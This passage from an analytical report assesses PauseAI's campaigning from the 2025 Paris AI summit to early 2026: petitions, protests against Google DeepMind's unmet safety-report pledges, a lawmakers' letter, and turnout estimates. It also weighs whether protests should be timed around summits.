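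None of this proves that the campaign had no effect. Measuring its effect would require knowing what governments would have agreed to without it, which the declaration alone doesn't show. PauseAI's petition came earlier, when the drafting may have been more open, and its volunteers also write to politicians. They could have helped keep a sentence on safety in a text that would otherwise have had none, but it is just as easy to imagine that they irritated someone into cutting one. Either would be consistent with the campaign's demand going unmet, so that outcome is weak evidence of its influence.

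Earlier drafts would be more useful. If the safety paragraph grew after PauseAI contacted the drafters, and an internal email gave that contact as the reason, the case for the campaign's influence would be strong. An official's recollection would also help, especially from someone with no reason to flatter the campaigners. PauseAI reports that at its conference in the European Parliament, a member told the group she agreed with it but could not act without public support. This shows that PauseAI had reached a politician and learned what was stopping her. It would be evidence of an effect if she later tabled an amendment and credited the campaign.

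Effects on the movement itself should be easier to detect. Organisers can count how many people join in the month before a protest and the month after, and compare cities that held one with similar cities that did not. They can also ask newcomers where they heard of the group. PauseAI was not yet tracking participation in February 2025, so it probably cannot reconstruct these figures now.

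## Choosing when and where to protest after Paris

The protests of February 2025 led to at least one new chapter. PauseAI Australia's *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again*, a petition from January 2026, says the Melbourne protest inspired a man named Peter to found a group in Canberra. He now helps run the national organisation.

PauseAI has published no known review of what its Paris campaign achieved. The closest thing is a comment by Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, under his post *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026). He called the small London turnout in February 2025 an "anomaly" and attributed it to his own preparation rather than the choice of a summit, saying he had been busy and had put far less work into that protest than into others.

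Over the next year PauseAI drew its biggest crowds on dates it chose itself. But it still campaigned over the next summit, in Delhi, and its first big protest after Paris was about a promise made at the Seoul summit, so its choice of dates doesn't prove that it had decided to give up on summits.

### A broken promise at Google DeepMind

Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report. According to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a Google manager explained that the release was experimental. Google published a short report on 16 April that did not mention outside testers. Twelve days later it added that outside testers had been involved, but did not name them. When Fortune magazine asked whether Britain's AI Security Institute had taken part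 in the testing, Google did not answer.

PauseAI accused Google of violating the spirit of its pledge to assess risks before deployment, and of explicitly breaking its pledge to explain what role governments and other outsiders played in testing. The second accusation is stronger, because Google had promised an explanation and then declined to give one. On the first, it could dispute whether an experimental release counts as deployment.

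On 30 June 2025, PauseAI members held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office. PauseAI asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name the outside testers of each model and say when they tested it. PauseAI still described a moratorium as its ultimate goal, but Google DeepMind could grant these three requests without waiting for a rival or a foreign government, and anyone could check whether it had done so.

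PauseAI scheduled the protest around its own conference. PauseAI UK's *PauseCon London 2025* invited volunteers to a training weekend on 28 and 29 June and promised to use "having so many of us together" to hold the group's biggest protest. About 60 people came to the conference. Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* reports that one protester had flown in from Philadelphia. Pairing a protest with a conference is a sensible way to increase turnout, but a crowd of visiting activists is weak evidence of how many Londoners care about the issue.

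Google DeepMind told Loubser that it continued to "evolve" its testing and reporting, which committed it to none of the three requests.

### The politicians' letter and Gemini 3 Pro

PauseAI UK then took the same complaint to Parliament. Its members emailed their MPs, and on 29 August it published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. TIME's report, *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*, names the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron among the signatories. Miller later counted 63 signatories. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that they called Google's conduct "a troubling breach of trust" and repeated the three requests from June.

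A couple of months later, Google gave the AI Security Institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release. Miller lists this beside the letter in his account of the group's record, and notes TIME's finding that the institute got no such access to Gemini 2.5 Pro. He clearly suggests that the letter may have caused the change, though he doesn't say so outright.

The evidence for this is weak. Google told Nolan in August that the institute had tested Gemini 2.5, which is consistent with TIME's finding if the testing came after release. So Google and the institute were already working together, and earlier access may have been the next step anyway. The politicians wanted Google to disclose who tested its models and when, and had not asked for early access. Journalists had also been pressing the company since April.

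Still, Google changed its behaviour on a matter that had just embarrassed it, and the change was fairly easy to make. The letter may have helped a little. Showing that it did would require testimony from someone at Google or the institute, or proof that Google agreed to the access only after 29 August.

The effects in Parliament are easier to trace. Several signatories spoke in a December 2025 debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK had proposed. Miller believes that three MPs used the group's notes in their speeches, and says that one of them, Iqbal Mohamed, tabled the group's proposed amendment to a cyber security bill. Tabling an amendment achieves far less than passing one, but the Paris protests are not known to have produced anything comparable. Another approach to Parliament, a documentary screening in October, was less successful, drawing two MPs, one peer and a few staff.

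### Delhi and Brussels in February 2026

For the AI Impact Summit, which opened in New Delhi on 16 February 2026, PauseAI organised a petition and a tool for emailing policymakers. PauseAI's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* lists working versions of the tool for thirteen countries. The group asked for compulsory independent safety tests before companies deploy the most powerful models, international oversight with real powers, and binding commitments. As in Paris, its formal requests did not include a pause. There is no known record of a PauseAI street protest in Delhi, and the group had no organised presence in Asia.

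The international petition reached 1,000 signatures on 12 February, according to PauseAI Global's *1.000+ signatures and counting!* (2026). The Australian version shows 6,796 signatures in one copy and 4,977 in another, probably because the copies date from different days. PauseAI Australia's event page for a Canberra workshop, *India Impact Summit*, lists one person as going. PauseAI promised to publish how many people took part and how many policymakers they contacted, but no such figures are known.

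The Delhi campaign corrected one fault of the Paris protests by emailing people at home who influence a country's position. But it started even later, as PauseAI Australia launched its petition 16 days before the summit, compared with 24 days for the Paris petition.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Taking stock* records that the summit produced a voluntary declaration with 92 signatories, including the United States and China. According to BOOM's *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit*, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people had discussed loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever" but that it did not make it into the official outcome.

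On Monday 23 February, just after the Delhi summit, PauseAI held a conference inside the European Parliament and a demonstration outside. PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* explains that the group had originally planned the event for December and moved it so that the computer scientist Stuart Russell could come, not to respond to the summit.

This time PauseAI made a pause its first demand, calling on the EU to open negotiations for a global treaty to halt AI development beyond the current state of the art, with monitoring of computing power and red lines that governments could enforce. About 100 people demonstrated, according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*.

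PauseAI claims the result stated in that article's title. Brando Benifei, a leading author of the EU's AI Act, called loss of control a real threat, and Saskia Bricmont said that political momentum was building towards a moratorium. PauseAI had got no comparable statement from a politician in Paris. But politicians who accept an invitation from a group called PauseAI are probably sympathetic already, and Bricmont told the group that she needed more public support.

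### The London march

Five days later, on 28 February, PauseAI UK and a new group, Pull the Plug, led a march from OpenAI's London office past those of Meta and Google. They demanded that the heads of AI companies publicly agree in principle to pause if all the others did and independent auditors checked. In its invitation, PauseAI counted Hassabis as the first of three to agree, because he had already told a reporter he would support such a pause.

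Hassabis made his remark before the march, and PauseAI's only evidence that it had influenced him was that it had been asking for two years. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), one marcher recalled his exact words as "I think so".

Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September 2026, and that Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him. Amodei still opposes a general pause. The executives had moved somewhat closer to the marchers' position, but the speed of AI progress that year probably explains this better than a march six months earlier.

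Pull the Plug brought people with other concerns. Its founders are a former film story editor and a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, and it wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Marchers told Transformer's reporter about data centres, water and stolen artwork. One invited speaker, who had won a class action against Apple, criticised corporate power and barely mentioned AI.

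*Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, written by someone who fears extinction from AI but is otherwise fairly keen on it, describes much of this as generic anti-corporate politics and expresses reluctance to join another joint march. A PauseAI volunteer replied that turnout had risen and the message had been diluted only a little.

PauseAI's leaders later wrote that people who came because of present harms had "converged on the pause ask" at the assembly after the march. Another participant disputed this, saying the organisers had agreed on the demand beforehand and that nobody seemed to change their mind. Participants sat at tables and listed their worries. Extinction came first in the final summary, but as one item in a long list, and one table reported agreeing that people should be able to hide the AI button in WhatsApp. The event provides little evidence that a joint march wins people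 over to a pause.

### How fast the protests grew

PauseAI (2026) said that more than 300 people marched. Transformer estimated 300 at the peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. Evans (2026) put the opening rally at 100 in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, while a volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) claimed "thousands". About 300 is the best figure, though Miller himself calls it highly uncertain.

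Miller has written that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests doubles roughly every seven months. The doubling time is the number of months between two protests, multiplied by log 2 and divided by the log of the ratio of the later crowd to the earlier one. If 100 people came to Google DeepMind in June 2025 and 300 marched eight months later, attendance doubled about every five months. But Miller says PauseAI and Pull the Plug supporters marched in equal numbers, and counting only PauseAI's 150 gives a doubling time of about fourteen months.

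The starting figure is also uncertain. PauseAI forecast that "more than 100" people would come in June, and Foot repeated that figure in *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI*, but Transformer later wrote that only "a few dozen" came. If 40 people came in June and 150 in February, the doubling time falls to about four months.

One marcher guessed from sign-ups that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one, which would leave PauseAI with 75 people and perhaps no growth. Miller disagrees. He says PauseAI had more sign-ups and that 150 is slightly low, because many people came for both groups. When a commenter challenged the seven-month figure, Miller said he hadn't meant it as a specific number.

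London's protests have grown since February 2025, when Westminster Extra counted only about 20 people. Miller expects progress in AI to drive further growth, but his explanation for the low February turnout is more useful to someone planning a protest. He said that turnout always depends heavily on the work put into organising.

### Arguments about summit dates

PauseAI's main argument for protesting at summits is that governments have to meet to agree a treaty. But a meeting may do little to help. At the Delhi summit, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The demand made in Brussels doesn't depend on a summit, since the EU could call for treaty talks without waiting for the next one.

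Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, call summits "frenzied media events" because the heads of technology companies attend. But they add that in the news from Paris, Macron's boasts about French companies outlasted the official theme of public-interest AI. If the host's theme can get lost in the coverage, a protest by 20 people can too.

According to Miller, the London march appeared in the Wall Street Journal and MIT Technology Review even though there was no summit to attract reporters. But it was also much bigger than the Paris protests, so the comparison doesn't show how much the date mattered. A march held on a separate date also still competes with other news. One volunteer thought that war with Iran and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had reduced the London march's coverage somewhat.

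Another advantage is that a summit gives new groups a shared date, though this is an inference from the Paris record and not PauseAI's own argument. A volunteer with a dozen supporters in Melbourne had a reason to act that weekend and a text to copy. PauseAI could set its own date, but a summit also gives local newspapers a reason to ask what their government is doing about AI.

By contrast, Deshmukh and colleagues ask whether civil society should engage with summits at all. They find the organisers opaque and much of the consultation a formality, and think campaigns against the industry are most effective at the national and local levels. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reports that, after Delhi, a coalition of digital rights groups complained that the summit had not meaningfully taken up grassroots recommendations.

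The Paris protests also showed that a summit's agenda may be settled before campaigners try to influence it. Campaigners could argue for starting earlier, while the host is still collecting ideas, but PauseAI hasn't tested this because it started late for Paris and even later for Delhi.

Protest may still be useful when a summit has no session on safety to influence, because critics can sometimes draw attention to what a programme leaves out. Deshmukh and colleagues recall that the Bletchley summit's focus on future catastrophe provoked a heated debate about harms already happening. Critics of that focus had powerful help, though, because Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, also called for attention to existing harms that week.

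The hardest objection to answer is that delegates can't open treaty talks without a mandate, however large the protest outside. Ministers can change that mandate, but this is a reason to protest in national capitals months before a summit, when ministers are still deciding what their delegates may agree to.

### Showing politicians the numbers

By 2026, PauseAI's leaders were explaining the purpose of protests differently. Maxime Fournes and Matilda da Rui, the deputy director of PauseAI UK, argued that politicians who privately agree with the group do nothing because too few voters press them to act. They said PauseAI should therefore build a constituency and use protests to show how large and serious it is.

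On that view, the best date is the one when the most people will come, and it hardly matters whether diplomats are meeting. The drawback is that politicians can also see when turnout is low, and a march of three hundred people, though large for PauseAI, is very small for London.

Joep Meindertsma has said that lobbying achieved more than protest. The clearest results in the year after Paris, the letter and the amendment, support his view because they came from members contacting their MPs. But the effects of the two methods are hard to separate, since the letter and the June protest were about the same complaint. Lobbying also had a result in Australia, where volunteers report that one letter from a Tasmanian member was enough to get an offer of a meeting.

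Some sympathetic critics doubt that PauseAI is the right group to build this constituency. A member of the French AI safety centre CeSIA, who thinks PauseAI is well worth funding, pointed out that a Future of Life Institute statement on superintelligence had won far more support than a similar one from PauseAI. Many people seem to want a pause but not to be associated with the group. Fournes replied that collecting signatures is shallower work than organising people who will persuade their friends and neighbours.

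A prospective donor raised a more serious doubt, pointing out that PauseAI has no chapters in the United States or China, whose companies build the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI US is a separate organisation. The donor guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if American rather than Australian policymakers proposed it, but admitted having no evidence for the figure.

Fournes had given a partial answer in Brussels, where he told members of the European Parliament that other countries had built the Paris climate agreement despite years of American resistance, and that makers of advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. The climate comparison is weak because other countries can cut their own emissions without the United States, but a pause that left out American companies would not stop the leading developers. ASML gives Europe more leverage. In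 December 2025, PauseAI protested in Amsterdam to urge the company and the Dutch government to stop supplying developers of superintelligence, according to its list of campaigns.

### Geneva and Britain's G20 year

Switzerland will host the next summit in the series in Geneva in 2027, according to Wikipedia's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*. If the Swiss consult outsiders as the French did, PauseAI's best chance to get safety back on the programme will come months before the summit opens.

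Britain's G20 presidency the same year may suit PauseAI better. The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Andy Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

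The usual objections to timing protests around a summit are weaker here. The host has put human control on the agenda, the G20 includes both the United States and China, and the government drafting the proposal is based in the city where PauseAI draws its largest crowds. The delegates may still lack a mandate to agree to anything binding, and Burnham's plan does not include a pause. PauseAI could ask for one anyway, or for something narrower, such as a duty to stop training a model that fails an independent check. It would do better to protest in Westminster while ministers are drafting the compact than to wait for the leaders to arrive.
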